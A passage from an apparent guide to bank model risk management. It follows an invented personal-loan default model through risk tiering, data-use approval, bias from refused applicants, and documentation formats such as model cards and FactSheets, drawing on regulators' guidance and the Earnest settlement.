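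Most of the loan model's entry is blank on the day of the proposal. The blanks become useful later, because a search for models with a deployment date but no review date would find any that went live without validation. Such a search might have caught a model like the one JPMorgan ran for several years without approval.

### From facts to a rating

The Federal Reserve describes the rating in two steps. The bank first assesses the model's materiality, which combines exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much the model's output matters to business decisions, and a bank can measure it by the size of the portfolio. Purpose is a judgment about what the model is for, and models that help a bank meet regulatory requirements or manage its financial risks generally rate higher. The bank then considers the model's inherent risk in light of its materiality. Inherent risk comes from the model's complexity,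 its assumptions, the quality of its inputs and the limits of its data. A model with high inherent risk but very low materiality therefore needs little attention.

OSFI sorts its factors by how a firm would measure them. The quantitative factors are the importance, size and growth of the portfolio, and the possible operational, security or financial impact. The qualitative factors include business use, complexity or autonomy, the reliability of the data, effects on customers, and regulatory risk. The quantitative factors roughly match what the American scheme calls exposure, but the qualitative ones combine purpose with factors that the American scheme puts under inherent risk. A firm that scored each Canadian list separately would mix how much a failure would matter with how likely it is. OSFI allows firms to regroup the factors under "vulnerability and materiality", which avoids this problem.

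It also helps to consider growth and effects on customers when rating a model's size. If the invented bank plans to triple its personal loans, they will soon equal 10% of its present assets instead of about 3%. The model will assess 100,000 applications a year, so it may be one of the bank's largest by number of people affected, a measure of size that the Prudential Regulation Authority also accepts.

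The term "inherent risk" can cause confusion because its meaning differs between countries. The Federal Reserve treats it as one part of the rating, separate from materiality, while in Canada it means the whole risk before any controls, including materiality. Kiritz and colleagues explain why most firms rate models before taking controls into account. If good controls lowered a model's tier, the firm would then reduce the controls, and the model would look riskier at the next review and move back up. A firm would also struggle to compare a validated model with one that nobody has yet checked for faults.

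Opinions differ somewhat on how much complexity should count. Singapore's draft guidelines had firms rate each use of AI by its impact, its complexity and the firm's reliance on it, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. ASIFMA (2026), a trade association for financial firms in Asia, urged the regulator not to make complexity a primary driver of the rating, because risk also depends on how a firm uses AI and what a failure would do. The OCC similarly suggests that banks may rate AI agents by consequences, autonomy and human oversight. Complexity still deserves some weight, because a bank that ignored it would give the old scorecard and several hundred trees the same rating, although an error is much harder to find in the trees. Singapore's final guidelines, issued on October 7, 2026 and taking effect a year later, let firms tailor their approach to their own risks, according to Xinhua's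 *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026).

### Scoring the loan model

None of these supervisors provides a formula, so each firm has to write its own. Suppose the invented bank scores every factor from 1 (low) to 3 (high).

| Factor | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 1 | Personal loans are about 3% of the bank's assets |
| Purpose | 3 | The bank will use the estimates to decide who gets credit |
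| Inherent risk | 3 | The method is complex, and the bank has no outcomes for applicants it refused |

One rule is to average the three scores. They add up to 7, so the average is 2.33, which the bank rounds to 2, and the model goes in the middle tier. Another rule follows the American two-step approach. The bank first takes the higher of the exposure and purpose scores as materiality, which gives 3. It then compares materiality with inherent risk, which is also 3. Both have the highest possible score, so the model goes in the top tier.

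The model is the same in both calculations. Averaging lets a small portfolio offset an important purpose for every model at the bank. With averaging, a model that scores 1 for exposure can never total more than 7, so no model of a small portfolio could reach the top tier, however complex it was or whatever the bank used it for. Taking the higher score is closer to the Federal Reserve's guidance, which calls for more rigorous oversight of models that are highly material "either through model exposure or purpose".

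More elaborate methods can have the same weakness. Kiritz and colleagues describe a decision tree in which the first question is whether a model measures risk, price or value, and the second is whether the firm uses it for critical decisions or official reports. The loan model would get a yes to both. The last question is whether exposure exceeds a threshold. None of the questions covers complexity, so a model with two yeses but a small portfolio goes in the moderate tier even if it is complex.

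Most firms use weighted scorecards instead, and some add overrides for cases where the total puts a model in the wrong tier. In the paper's sample scorecard, a model needs 80 points out of 100 for the top tier. One model scores 59 but is still placed there because the firm uses it in capital stress tests. The invented bank could keep its average and add a similar override for any model used to decide who gets credit. That would fix this case, but the bank would have to identify in advance every purpose that needs an override.

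Taking the higher score may also put too many models in the top tier. Kiritz and colleagues suggest that a higher tier with more than about 30% to 40% of a firm's models is probably too broad, and that any tier with fewer than about 10% is too narrow. These figures come from their experience with clients rather than a systematic survey. They also describe a firm that validated every model to a single high standard. Its validators fell so far behind that they held up the business. The firm then tried to reduce the load by excluding all nonstatistical models, which got it into trouble with supervisors because some of those models dealt with money laundering and stress testing.

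### What the tier changes

Under the Canadian guideline, a model's risk rating determines how deeply and how often the firm validates the model, how the firm documents and monitors it, how senior the approver must be, and how soon the firm reviews the rating. The invented bank might set its requirements as follows.

| | Low tier | Middle tier | Top tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation before use | A validator reads the developers' tests | A validator reruns the main tests | A team draws its own data and builds a competing model |
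| Documentation | A few pages | Full development document | Full document, with the simpler methods considered and why the developers rejected them |
| Approver | Head of model risk | Chief risk officer | Model risk committee |
| Monitoring | Once a year | Every quarter | Every month |
| Next full validation | After three years | After two years | After one year |

Rating the loan model in the top tier instead of the middle one could save the bank a lot of money. Suppose again that the developers' data leaves out loans the bank sold to debt collectors. A validator who reruns the developers' tests on that data would get the same results and miss the gap. A team that draws its own records is much more likely to notice that some defaulted loans are missing, before the bank makes loans that produce about $30 million of unexpected defaults.

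### Wrong ratings and missing models

British supervisors have found ratings that contradict firms' own rules. In slides for its October 2025 meetings with chief risk officers, the PRA gave the example of a policy that requires AI models to be rated at least medium for complexity, alongside an inventory that lists AI models as low. It did not say how many firms had done this. KPMG's (2026) summary of the PRA's priorities for the year included fixing shortcomings against SS1/23, so some problems evidently remained.

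An AI model rated below the policy's minimum is one of the easier failures to find, since anyone can search the inventory for AI models with low ratings. The register's software can easily prevent it by rejecting such ratings, but it cannot detect when a developer has described a machine-learning model as something simpler. The Prudential Regulation Authority expects validators to reassess each model's tier, and the information behind it, whenever they validate the model.

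A bank can also rate every model correctly and still underestimate its total risk. The PRA warned that models that look minor individually can add up to a larger risk if a firm uses the same AI technique across several portfolios or countries. Suppose the invented bank reuses the loan model's code and data for four other products, each with $1.5 billion of loans. Each of the five models covers about 3% of assets, but together they cover $7.5 billion, or about 17%. Unrelated errors in these models might partly cancel out, but a shared error would push every estimate in the same direction. If all five leave out the loans sold to collectors and underestimate defaults by two percentage points, the bank faces $150 million of unexpected defaults, compared with $30 million if only one model had the error.

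The bank can't see this from any single entry in the register. Someone has to group the models by technique, data source and supplier, and add up the business that depends on each group. The Federal Reserve considers it sound practice to assess risk in aggregate, looking for shared assumptions, data and methods and for models that use one another's outputs. The bank could then give all five models the tier that fits their combined exposure, or validate the shared code and data once to the top standard. The second option costs less, but each portfolio would still need its own test, because card customers may not behave like personal-loan customers.

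Unregistered models are harder to find. Australia's supervisor of banks and insurers, APRA (2026), examined a group of large firms in late 2025 and found staff using AI tools outside approved controls. Many firms relied on written policy or later checks instead of technical barriers. This evidence is indirect, because APRA was writing mainly about security and not every AI tool is a model. The consultancy Oliver Wyman (2025) provides more direct evidence. Its discussion with model risk heads from 10 British banks and building societies confirmed that early experiments with AI had exposed gaps in how firms classify and register models.

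An auditor may discover an unregistered model by asking where a number in a committee paper came from. A bank can also look for others by comparing the register with the programs on its servers and its payments to software suppliers. To prevent new cases, it can have its release system reject any model without an ID, although this won't catch a spreadsheet on someone's laptop. Making registration quick for minor models probably also helps. Kiritz and colleagues suspect that the firm with a single high standard had many low-risk models that staff never reported.

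Even when a team registers its model, it has a reason to understate its risk, since a lower tier means less work and an earlier launch. The owner usually supplies the facts for the rating, and under the British statement is accountable for getting the tier right. The head of consumer lending could write that the loan model "supports" loan officers' decisions, and score its purpose as 2 instead of 3. Materiality would then be 2, and the model would miss the top tier. There are no good figures on how often this happens, but signs of it would include many scores just below a threshold, or validators nearly always correcting scores upward. For the loan model, the bank could count how often officers depart from the model's recommendation. If they do so for only 1 application in 100, the model is in effect making the decision.

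Some firms require owners to certify their answers every year. Others let the head of model risk raise a model's tier but not lower it, according to Kiritz and colleagues. This rule protects the head of model risk from pressure to lower a tier, but a cautious head can move more and more models into the top tier. Basing tiers on facts that other people can check, such as loan balances and the number of users, makes both problems less likely.

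## Approving data for a stated use

Once the invented loan model has a provisional rating, its developers ask for three sources of data: the bank's records of its own past loans, a feed from a credit bureau (a company that collects repayment records from many lenders), and account transactions that the bank gathers for a budgeting tool in its app. The bank already has all three on its systems, but that doesn't necessarily mean it may use them to decide who gets a loan.

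The Canadian guideline has no separate approval step for data. OSFI expects a model's data to suit the model's intended use. A firm could leave this check to its validators, but they would do it after data scientists had built the model around the data, when removing a source may mean starting again. Validators of different models may also duplicate work by separately tracing the origin of the same dataset.

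A firm can establish the facts about a dataset once, but it has to judge whether the data suit each new use. Part of that judgment is legal, because customers and suppliers allow their data to be used for some purposes and not others. Part is statistical. For example, a bank's loan history is excellent for forecasting how much its current borrowers will repay, because it covers exactly those people, but it is less suitable for judging new applicants because it has no outcomes for anyone the bank turned away.

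### From request to decision

The request begins with the purpose, here to estimate an applicant's chance of defaulting within 12 months and help decide whether to lend. The developers name the data's source and its owner, who is responsible for the data and can explain it. Lawyers and privacy staff then check the legal basis or consent, the license terms, and any personal or sensitive fields. They do this before anyone tests the data, because testing means opening the records, which the bank may have no right to do for the new purpose. The next items are lineage (the documented path of the data from its source to the model), quality, and representativeness. The last are how long the bank may keep the data, the decision, and the date the approval expires.

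The three requests might look like this.

| Step | Own loan history | Credit-bureau feed | Budgeting transactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source and owner | Loan ledger; head of loan operations | Outside bureau; manager of the bureau contract | Banking app; head of digital banking |
| Legal basis or consent | Lawyers clear lending records for credit modeling | Applicants agree to a credit check | Customers agreed only to budgeting help |
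| License terms | None | Credit decisions, but not marketing | None |
| Personal and sensitive fields | Names and account numbers come out | Names and account numbers come out | Payments can reveal illness, religion or union membership |
| Lineage | Ledger to data warehouse to training table | Bureau file to training table; earlier steps partly unknown | Not examined |
| Quality tests | Loan counts must match the ledger | Sample of files must match the bureau's own copy | Not run |
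| Representativeness | Borrowers only | Also covers refused applicants, but thin on people new to credit | Not tested; users of the tool only |
| Retention | Seven years | Until the contract ends | As long as the customer uses the tool |
| Decision | Approved with conditions | Approved | Refused |
| Expiry | Two years | End of contract | None |

The bank refuses the third source because customers let it use their transactions to sort their spending into categories such as rent and groceries, and nobody asked them whether it could also judge their credit. The bank would need their permission for the new use. Suppose 20,000 of its 100,000 yearly applicants use the spending tool and half of them agree. The bank would then have transactions for 10% of applicants, and they might well have tidier finances than the rest. The bank could therefore reconsider the request if customers consented, but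 consent alone would not be enough to approve it. The bank would also need a plan for customers who later withdraw consent, since deleting their records does not remove the records' effect on a model that has already been fitted.

The bank approves the bureau feed only for the stated use. If the marketing department wants to use the same feed to choose customers for a credit-card mailing, it must submit a new request, which the bank will probably refuse because of the contract. The bank may also never learn how the bureau calculates some of the fields. In SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve and OCC say that the principles of model risk management still apply to outside products, including data, even when the supplier doesn't disclose its methods.

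An approval can also end before its expiry date. OSFI lists new data sources, changed definitions and shifts in data quality as events that should prompt a review of the model, and a bank could sensibly review its approval of the data after the same events. For example, if the invented bank starts counting a loan as defaulted after 60 days of missed payments instead of 90, its old and new records will use different definitions of default.

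### Checking the five properties

The people who decide on a request can check the data against E-23, under which data for developing a model should be accurate, representative, compliant, traceable and timely.

OSFI mentions checking accuracy by looking for outliers, missing values and inconsistencies. These checks can find an income of $4 million that should be $40,000, or a loan that closed before it opened, but not loans that are absent altogether, such as the ones the invented bank sold to debt collectors. Suppose the bank made 50,000 personal loans in the period the data covers, and 3,000 of them defaulted. If 1,040 of the defaulted loans are missing, the default rate in the data falls from 6% to 4%. The table is still about 98% complete, so it would pass a rule that accepts anything above 95%. The bank would catch the gap by comparing the number of loans with the ledger and checking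 what the missing ones have in common.

Compliance means meeting the law, regulators' requirements and the firm's own rules on ethics and privacy. Privacy staff can check it by comparing each field with the wording of the consent or contract. Removing a sensitive field is often not enough, because another field can partly stand in for it, as ZIP code can for race. Validators therefore also have to test the finished model for differences between groups.

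To check that data is traceable, someone picks a few fields and follows them back to where they started. The "monthly income" in the training table may come from an application form that asked for annual income until 2021, and may have been converted without anyone recording it. Large banks find this hard. The main international standard is BCBS 239, the Basel Committee's 2013 principles for how banks combine and report risk data. By mid-2022, only 2 of 31 global banks fully complied with it, and several lacked complete lineage, according to the Basel Committee's *Progress in adopting the Principles for effective risk data aggregation* (2023). The Committee's *Implementation of the Principles for effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting* (2026) still describes lineage as a challenge and attributes this to old systems and data scattered across many of them.

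Data is timely if the firm updates it often enough for the purpose. In the bureau feed, though, records can also be too new. The developers need each applicant's file as it stood on the day of the application. Today's file would include any payments the borrower has since missed on the loan being modeled. A model built on those files would look excellent in testing but do badly on new applicants, who have no such entries yet.

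Representative data reflects the people the model will be used on. The simplest check is to compare the dataset with recent applications by age, region, income and sales channel. The bank's loan history can match recent applications fairly well on all of these and still have a serious gap.

### Applicants the bank turned away

The loan history covers only people who were given loans. Suppose 5,000 people with two recent missed payments applied during those years. The old scorecard rejected them all, but loan officers overrode it for 500 applicants who had, for example, a signed offer for a better job. The data has no field for such evidence. Of these 500 people, 25 (5%) defaulted. Suppose 20% of the other 4,500, or 900 people, would have defaulted if given loans.

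The true default rate for the whole group is 925 in 5,000, or 18.5%, but the developers can see only the 5% rate. A model fitted to this data would treat two missed payments as a mild warning. If the bank lends to anyone with an estimate below 8%, it could approve all of the next 5,000 such applicants, expecting 250 defaults and getting 925.

Testing on held-back loans would not reveal the mistake. In slides for an October 2025 roundtable on AI and machine learning, the PRA said that training and test sets come from the same sample, so the usual split may miss the problem when that sample does not represent the target population. It added that machine-learning models are especially prone to overfitting (fitting accidents of the data that do not recur), that unrepresentative data makes this worse, and that large and varied datasets often help. For the invented bank, another 100,000 approved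 loans would help with overfitting but would do little to make up for the missing data on people it refused.

A lender may have no loan outcomes for some kinds of applicant. *Hidden Tails* (2026) examines 390,644 applications from 2012 to LendingClub, an American online lender. Almost half had recorded credit scores below 660, the lender's minimum, and none of these led to a loan. Gradient-boosted trees handle such gaps poorly because they cannot extend a trend beyond the values in their training data. The paper compares three models by their errors in the worst cases. A model that gave extra weight to defaults ranked best when tested on issued loans alone, but worst when tested on estimated outcomes for all applicants, where boosting ranked best. This shows that a bank could pick the wrong model by testing only on the loans it made, though it does not prove that boosting was the right choice,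 because the second test relies on estimates.

Better evidence comes from Monedo, a lender that approved some applications for small loans in Spain at random. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) reports that borrowers fell at least three months behind on 39% of the 39,579 loans approved in the ordinary way and on 66% of the 1,967 approved at random.

This random sample let the researchers check how well a lender can judge a model without such a sample. They measured how well the model ranked risky applicants above safe ones, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Tests on accepted loans missed the model's true score by about 0.12, a large error. The researchers then added the refused applicants, giving each a simulated outcome drawn at random according to an earlier model's estimate of that person's risk. They calculated the score and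 averaged the results over many repetitions, which reduced the error to about 0.01.

Using the refused applicants to build a better model helped much less. With the best method, which Kozodoi and colleagues designed, the share of bad loans among those the model would accept fell from 23.9% to 22.1%. Treating everyone the lender had refused as a defaulter raised it to 31.4%. Monedo's customers were far riskier than a typical bank's, so the effects may differ in size at other lenders, though probably not in direction. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites other research in which tests on approved applicants misrepresented both the accuracy and the fairness of lending models.

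The invented bank could approve its loan history on the condition that the developers also use the application data of everyone the bank refused, and report their test results with and without estimated outcomes for these people. The bank could also collect some of the missing outcomes by lending to people it would normally refuse. If it lent $5,000 each to 1,000 such applicants, chosen at random, and 20% defaulted, it would lose up to $1 million. That is far less than an unexpected $30 million loss, but the experiment would also damage the credit records of the 200 people who defaulted. Lending only to applicants just below the cutoff would hurt fewer people and still cover the cases where the new model is most likely to change the decision.

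### Synthetic and proxy data

The made-up outcomes in the Spanish experiment are a simple kind of synthetic data, data that software generates to resemble real records. Firms use it to protect customers' privacy or to get more examples of something rare, such as fraud. Proxy data is real but measures something other than what the firm wants to know. The invented bank might use credit-card defaults as a proxy if it had made too few personal loans. OSFI accepts both kinds, as long as the firm has controls on their quality and documents their source and use.

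The main danger with synthetic data is that it can be mistaken for new evidence. If the bank generates a million artificial borrowers from its 50,000 real loans, it has more rows but knows nothing more about the applicants it refused. Approval should therefore require developers to label synthetic rows and test the model only on real ones. For proxy data, the bank needs some cases where it has both the proxy and the data it replaces, so that it can compare them. If 2,000 customers have both a card and a personal loan, for example, the bank can check how often those who default on one also default on the other.

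### Datasheets and Data Cards

Someone has to record all these answers where the next team can find them. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposes a datasheet for each dataset, modeled on the sheets that describe the characteristics and recommended uses of even simple electronic components. Its questions fall into seven groups: why the dataset was created, what it contains, how it was collected, how it was cleaned and labeled, what it is suitable for, who may receive it, and who maintains it. Several questions match steps in the bank's request almost exactly: whether people consented and can withdraw, whether a license or a retention limit applies, whether the sample represents the larger population, and which tasks the data should not be used for.

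The researchers tried drafts on product teams at two large technology companies and found that the teams tended to skip legal and ethical questions when these were grouped in one section, so they spread the questions through the document. After advice from outside lawyers, they also stopped asking whether a dataset complied with regulations and asked for the relevant facts instead. A bank could likewise ask "What exactly did customers agree to?", which the head of digital banking can answer by pasting in the consent screen. If the bank asked "Is this use compliant?", someone who isn't a lawyer might simply answer yes.

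Gebru and colleagues acknowledge that a datasheet does not prove what a dataset contains and is not a tool for tracking provenance, so the bank still needs its own tests and lineage records. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) adds that the datasheet's maintenance questions do not deal specifically with security. That is a serious omission for customer data, and the bank would have to add questions about who can open the data and how the bank protects it.

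Data Cards are shorter summaries for readers with different levels of expertise. *Data Cards* (Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson, 2022) describes a template with 31 themes, developed while making 22 cards with 12 teams at a large technology company. Each theme has questions at three levels of detail. For sensitive attributes, the first level covers whether the dataset has any, the second covers whether the team collected them on purpose or someone could infer them from other fields, and the third covers why the team included them and how they might affect the data's use. Teams found the third-level questions hardest because they had never written down the answers, but these were the answers that helped readers assess risk.

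When filling in the cards, teams copied a finished card for a similar dataset instead of starting from the template, and so repeated its errors. They deleted questions that seemed irrelevant, and later readers could not recover them. When they were unsure of an answer, they wrote "N/A". A reviewer at the invented bank who sees "N/A" beside "missing records" cannot tell whether no records are missing or nobody checked, so the form should offer "none", "unknown" and "not relevant" as separate answers.

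A completed card can still raise useful questions. The card for one image dataset reported that nearly 40% of the labels for people's apparent age were "unknown". Reviewers could not tell whether that was acceptable and asked how the team had decided when to label an age "unknown". Pushkarna and colleagues found that readers valued being told what was unknown as much as what was known.

### The Earnest settlement

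Earnest Operations, an American company that makes and refinances student loans, agreed in July 2025 to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million to settle allegations about how it decided on applications. The details come from the settlement, the *Assurance of Discontinuance*, which the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office filed in court. Earnest denies the allegations, and no court has ruled on them.

The central allegation is about Earnest's use of the Cohort Default Rate in its refinancing model until September 13, 2017. This US Department of Education figure measures the average rate of loan defaults at each college. An applicant whose college had a high rate could get a lower score, which meant worse terms or a refusal. According to the attorney general, using the rate penalized Black and Hispanic applicants more often than White ones and broke the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

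The Cohort Default Rate would have passed several steps of a data request because it comes from an official source and is easy to trace. But it describes colleges, and Earnest used it as a proxy for the reliability of individual borrowers, who had no control over how their classmates repaid. The settlement does not include the size of the racial difference or evidence on how well the variable predicted default, so an outsider cannot weigh one against the other. Earnest should have been able to, but the attorney general alleges that it never tested the effect of individual variables and never tested its models for disparate impact, which is when a rule that looks neutral produces worse results for a protected group.

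The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's press release *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025) emphasizes artificial intelligence, but Earnest's refinancing model was at first a scorecard. People chose its variables and weights because they expected them to predict default, and the attorney general alleges that Earnest had no firm procedure for checking whether they did. Earnest then designed a second model, for new student loans, at least partly to reproduce the first model's decisions. A model built that way copies earlier judgments about borrowers, whether or not those judgments were sound.

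Other alleged practices would have spoiled the data for later models. Until 2018, underwriters could override the model on approval and price, and they had no set practice for recording why. Earnest's loan history would therefore have the same flaw as the invented bank's 500 exceptions. Until June 2023, an automatic rule rejected every applicant who was neither a citizen nor a green-card holder, so Earnest had no repayment records for them.

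Earnest's policy required the compliance officer to receive written certification that any new lending criterion met the company's fair-lending rules, but the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleges that the officer never received any. A bank can make such a failure less likely by setting its database to block access to a data source until the system has a recorded approval for that use.

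Under the settlement, Earnest may not use the Cohort Default Rate or a college's rank in any model. It must set up a team with a named chair to oversee its algorithms, and let employees report concerns about bias without repercussions. It must test its lending models for fairness every year and after events such as a model update or a credible complaint. At least once a year, it must list every lending model, with the data used to train and test it, its settings, the dates it was in use and its fairness results. Earnest must report to the attorney general after a first compliance review and any corrections, and then every year for three years.

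Earnest must also document its algorithmic lending decisions and keep that documentation for four years. For each application, its data must include the inputs, the model's prediction, how the company used that prediction, whether it approved the loan, and the repayment history of any loan it made. A developer could see from these records whom Earnest refused and on what facts, but not which of those applicants would have repaid.

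## Writing the model record

The invented bank's data scientists try dozens of versions of a loan model before they are happy with one, and they make many choices that nobody outside the team knows about. Somebody then has to explain the model to people who weren't involved. According to *Evaluating a Methodology for Increasing AI Transparency* (Piorkowski, Richards and Hind, 2022), developers rarely record important decisions about data and algorithms as they make them.

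A loan officer wants to know within a minute when to distrust an estimate, while a validator needs enough detail to rebuild the model. No single document serves both well, so the bank needs a short summary and a long development document behind it. Researchers have proposed several formats for the summary, but they did not design any of them for a bank's approval process.

### Model cards

In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed that every released model come with a one- or two-page card. They were responding to failures such as commercial face recognition that made far more errors on darker-skinned women, which came to light only after companies were using the systems. People choosing a model had no way to find out beforehand which groups it worked well for.

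A model card has nine sections: model details, intended use, factors, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. Factors are the conditions under which accuracy may vary, such as a person's age, the type of camera or the lighting. The developers list the factors they think matter and the ones they tested, and explain any difference between the two lists. They give separate results for each tested factor and for combinations of factors, such as age with sex.

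The sample card for a smile detector shows why the breakdown is useful. When the model labeled older men as smiling, it was wrong much more often than for other groups, which a single accuracy figure would have hidden. Another sample card covers two versions of a model that scores online comments for toxicity. The early version did badly on sentences containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and the later one did much better, so a card for one version can mislead readers about another.

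For the loan model, the factors might be age, region, income and length of credit history. The section on intended use should also list uses that people might try by mistake. At the invented bank, these would include scoring shopkeepers.

Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that a card is only as accurate as its authors are honest, and doubt that any standard format could prevent misleading ones. The format also assumes a reader who is deciding whether to adopt somebody else's model. It has space for a contact address but not for an accountable owner, a risk tier, a validator's findings, an approval or an expiry date. A bank has to add all of these. (AI companies publish much longer documents, called system cards, for their general-purpose models.)

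### FactSheets

IBM researchers developed a different format, the factsheet, at about the same time (Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues, 2018, *FactSheets*). They modeled it on the supplier's declaration of conformity, in which a manufacturer states that its product meets a standard and reports its own tests as evidence. A factsheet covers purpose, basic performance, safety (including fairness and explainability), security, and lineage.

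It describes a whole AI service, which may combine several models, because a system made of safe parts can still be unsafe. This suits lending because an application to the invented bank goes through the loan model, a cutoff, an identity check and perhaps a fraud model. If the fraud model wrongly blocks people who have recently moved, the loan model's card would not show this.

Arnold and colleagues also wanted factsheets to be permanent. The supplier can add test results but not remove any, and a change to the service requires a new version. Anyone with access should be able to tell which version was running on a given day. If an applicant the bank refused in March complains in November, the bank then knows which model to examine. The researchers expected software to fill in most of the facts, since doing it by hand is laborious.

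In a supplier's declaration, the supplier assesses its own work. Arnold and colleagues recognized the risk that suppliers would choose flattering tests, and proposed that standards specify the metrics and test conditions. A bank can address the problem more directly by having an independent validator add a separate section that the developers can't edit.

### Asking the readers first

The same IBM group later tried to work out what belongs in a factsheet. Richards, Piorkowski and colleagues made factsheets for nearly two dozen models and concluded in *A Methodology for Creating AI FactSheets* (2020) that no single template would suit every case. Developers struggle to imagine what other people need to know, and readers often can't say what they need until someone helps them work it out.

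The factsheet method has seven steps. A small team interviews the people who will use the factsheet, then the people who know the facts, and drafts a template. The team fills in the template itself as a trial, and then the people who know the facts fill it in. The users try to do their jobs with the completed factsheet. The team then repeats the process for other audiences. Half an hour with one person in each role is enough to start.

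The team asks a validator what decisions she will make from the factsheet and how much she knows about the algorithm. It asks a data scientist what she did that nobody else knows about when she was building the model. At the invented bank, she might answer that the developers capped reported incomes at $300,000 because a few applicants had typed an extra zero.

Richards and colleagues give the example of a model that recognizes objects in photographs. A programmer choosing it from a catalog needs to know its inputs, outputs and accuracy. If a city wanted to use it to sort photos of graffiti, broken glass and other damage, an ethics board would ask about privacy and whether the model works worse on crowded streets, so that poorer areas get fewer repair crews.

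Piorkowski and colleagues then studied a healthcare AI group that used the method on four models over three months. They interviewed 16 people, 10 of them readers of the two finished factsheets. Nine of the 10 preferred the factsheets to their earlier documentation. One team member had skipped the interviews with readers to save time and ended up rewriting much of the draft.

Readers still wanted more information, and what they wanted depended on their jobs. The person handling regulation wanted known risks and what the team had done about them, and a researcher wanted details of how the team had cleaned the data. A business analyst and a customer-facing employee both asked which values of an accuracy measure count as good or bad.

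This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because all three researchers had helped design the method, and they asked people whether they liked the factsheets, not whether anyone made a better decision. The study is more useful for estimating how long a factsheet takes to produce. Individual team members spent between 6 and 24 hours, for a total of 39 hours on one of the finished factsheets and 33 on the other.

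### A label for doctors

Sendak, Gao and colleagues (2020) describe the origin of the "Model Facts" label in *Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users*. Their team at Duke University had a model that estimated a patient's risk of dying in the hospital, and planned to use it to start early conversations about care. At a planning meeting, someone asked whether the model could also help decide who went to intensive care, and this question led to the label.

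A 2015 study described a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. Their risk was lower in the data because hospitals had sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the estimates to decide who needed intensive care could have withheld the treatment that kept these patients alive. The invented bank's data has the same kind of flaw. Applicants with two missed payments look fairly safe because loan officers approved only those with good evidence in their favor.

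*Prospective and External Evaluation of a Machine Learning Model* includes a one-page fact sheet for the Duke model, which rules out using it to prioritize patients for intensive care. The Model Facts label, which built on this idea, resembles the leaflet in a box of medicine. It contains a summary, how the model calculates risk, how well it performs, directions for use and warnings. Each hospital needs its own version because the model may perform differently on that hospital's patients.

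The label is the best of these formats for loan officers because most of it is about what to do with an estimate. It is too short for a validator, though. Sendak and colleagues presented the label as a starting point that still needed rigorous testing.

### What supervisors want in writing

SR 11-7, the American guidance of 2011, called for documentation detailed enough for people unfamiliar with a model to understand how it operates, its limitations and its assumptions. A bank can test this by giving the development document to a data scientist from another department and asking them to rerun the model. The test is mainly useful when the original developers leave.

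The current guidance, SR 26-2, has two sentences under the heading "Documentation". In them, the Federal Reserve explains that adequate documentation can help a bank continue operations without interruption, track recommendations and exceptions, and fix faulty models. The guidance no longer includes the outsider test. Elsewhere, the agencies still describe validators as assessing and documenting a model's design, including its main assumptions, judgments and choices of data, so an American bank that wrote down very little would find validation difficult.

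OSFI is more specific. Under E-23, a firm's standards for developers should cover how to set up and run the model, its assumptions and method, its limitations and restrictions on use, how the firm creates and maintains the data, and the tests the developers performed. They should also cover expert judgment, including which experts took part and how they affected the output. If a credit officer persuaded the invented bank's developers to drop a field, the development document should give the officer's name and reasons.

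Annex IV of the EU's AI Act sets out the required documentation under nine headings: a general description of the system; its elements and how the provider developed it; its monitoring, functioning and control; why the performance metrics are appropriate; risk management; changes over the system's life; the technical standards applied; the EU declaration of conformity; and the plan for monitoring after release. Under these headings, the provider must describe cybersecurity, human oversight and risks to fundamental rights, which bank supervisors' lists largely leave out. Banks must keep this documentation with the records that EU financial law already requires.

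A bank can meet most of these expectations with one record to which several people contribute.

| Item | Who writes it | Who relies on it | Main origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose and permitted uses | Owner | Everyone | All formats; E-23; Annex IV |
| Uses not allowed | Owner, with developers | Loan officers; other departments | Model cards; Model Facts; E-23 |
| Data sources, period and cleaning | Developers | Validators | All formats; E-23; Annex IV |
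| Method, assumptions and expert judgment | Developers | Validators; future developers | E-23; Annex IV |
| How to set up and run the model | Developers | Technology staff; validators | E-23 |
| Test results, overall and by group | Developers | Validators; model risk committee | Model cards; Annex IV |
| Limits, and what to do about them | Developers, corrected by validators | Loan officers; committee | Model Facts; E-23 |
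| Human oversight | Owner | Loan officers; compliance staff | Annex IV |
| Validation findings and replies | Validators; owner replies | Committee; auditors | SR 26-2; E-23 |
| Approval, conditions and expiry | Committee | Loan officers; auditors | E-23; bank's own policy |
| Monitoring plan | Owner, with developers | Staff who run the checks | E-23; Annex IV |
| Changes between versions | Developers | Validators; auditors | FactSheets; Annex IV |

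The owner should write the purpose, even though the developers could probably do it faster. A head of consumer lending who has described how staff will use the estimates can't easily claim later to have expected something else.

### The loan model on one page

This is the summary the invented bank might send to its validators, before anyone has approved the model.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model and version | Personal-loan default model, version 1.0 (gradient-boosted trees) |
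| Status | Provisional top tier; awaiting validation; not approved for any use |
| Owner | Head of consumer lending |
| Purpose | Estimate an applicant's chance of falling 90 days behind within 12 months, to help decide on personal loans up to $40,000 |
| Uses not allowed | Small-business loans; loans above $40,000; marketing; capital calculations; applicants from price-comparison websites |
| Data period | Loans made January 2023 to December 2024, with outcomes to December 2025 |
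| Test data | 10,000 loans from the same period, chosen at random and held back from fitting |
| Ranking accuracy (AUC) | 0.78, against 0.75 for the old scorecard on the same loans; difference 0.03 (95% range 0.01 to 0.05) |
| Predicted and actual defaults | 4.0% predicted, 4.1% actual |
| Practical effect | Without the riskiest 2,000 of the 10,000 loans, 175 defaults would remain, against 195 using the scorecard |
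| Limit: short credit history | Under 24 months of history, the model predicted 4.5% and 7.0% defaulted (600 loans). A loan officer must review these applications by hand |
| Limit: missed payments | With two or more recent missed payments, the data covers only exceptions that officers approved. Ignore the estimate and refer to a senior officer |
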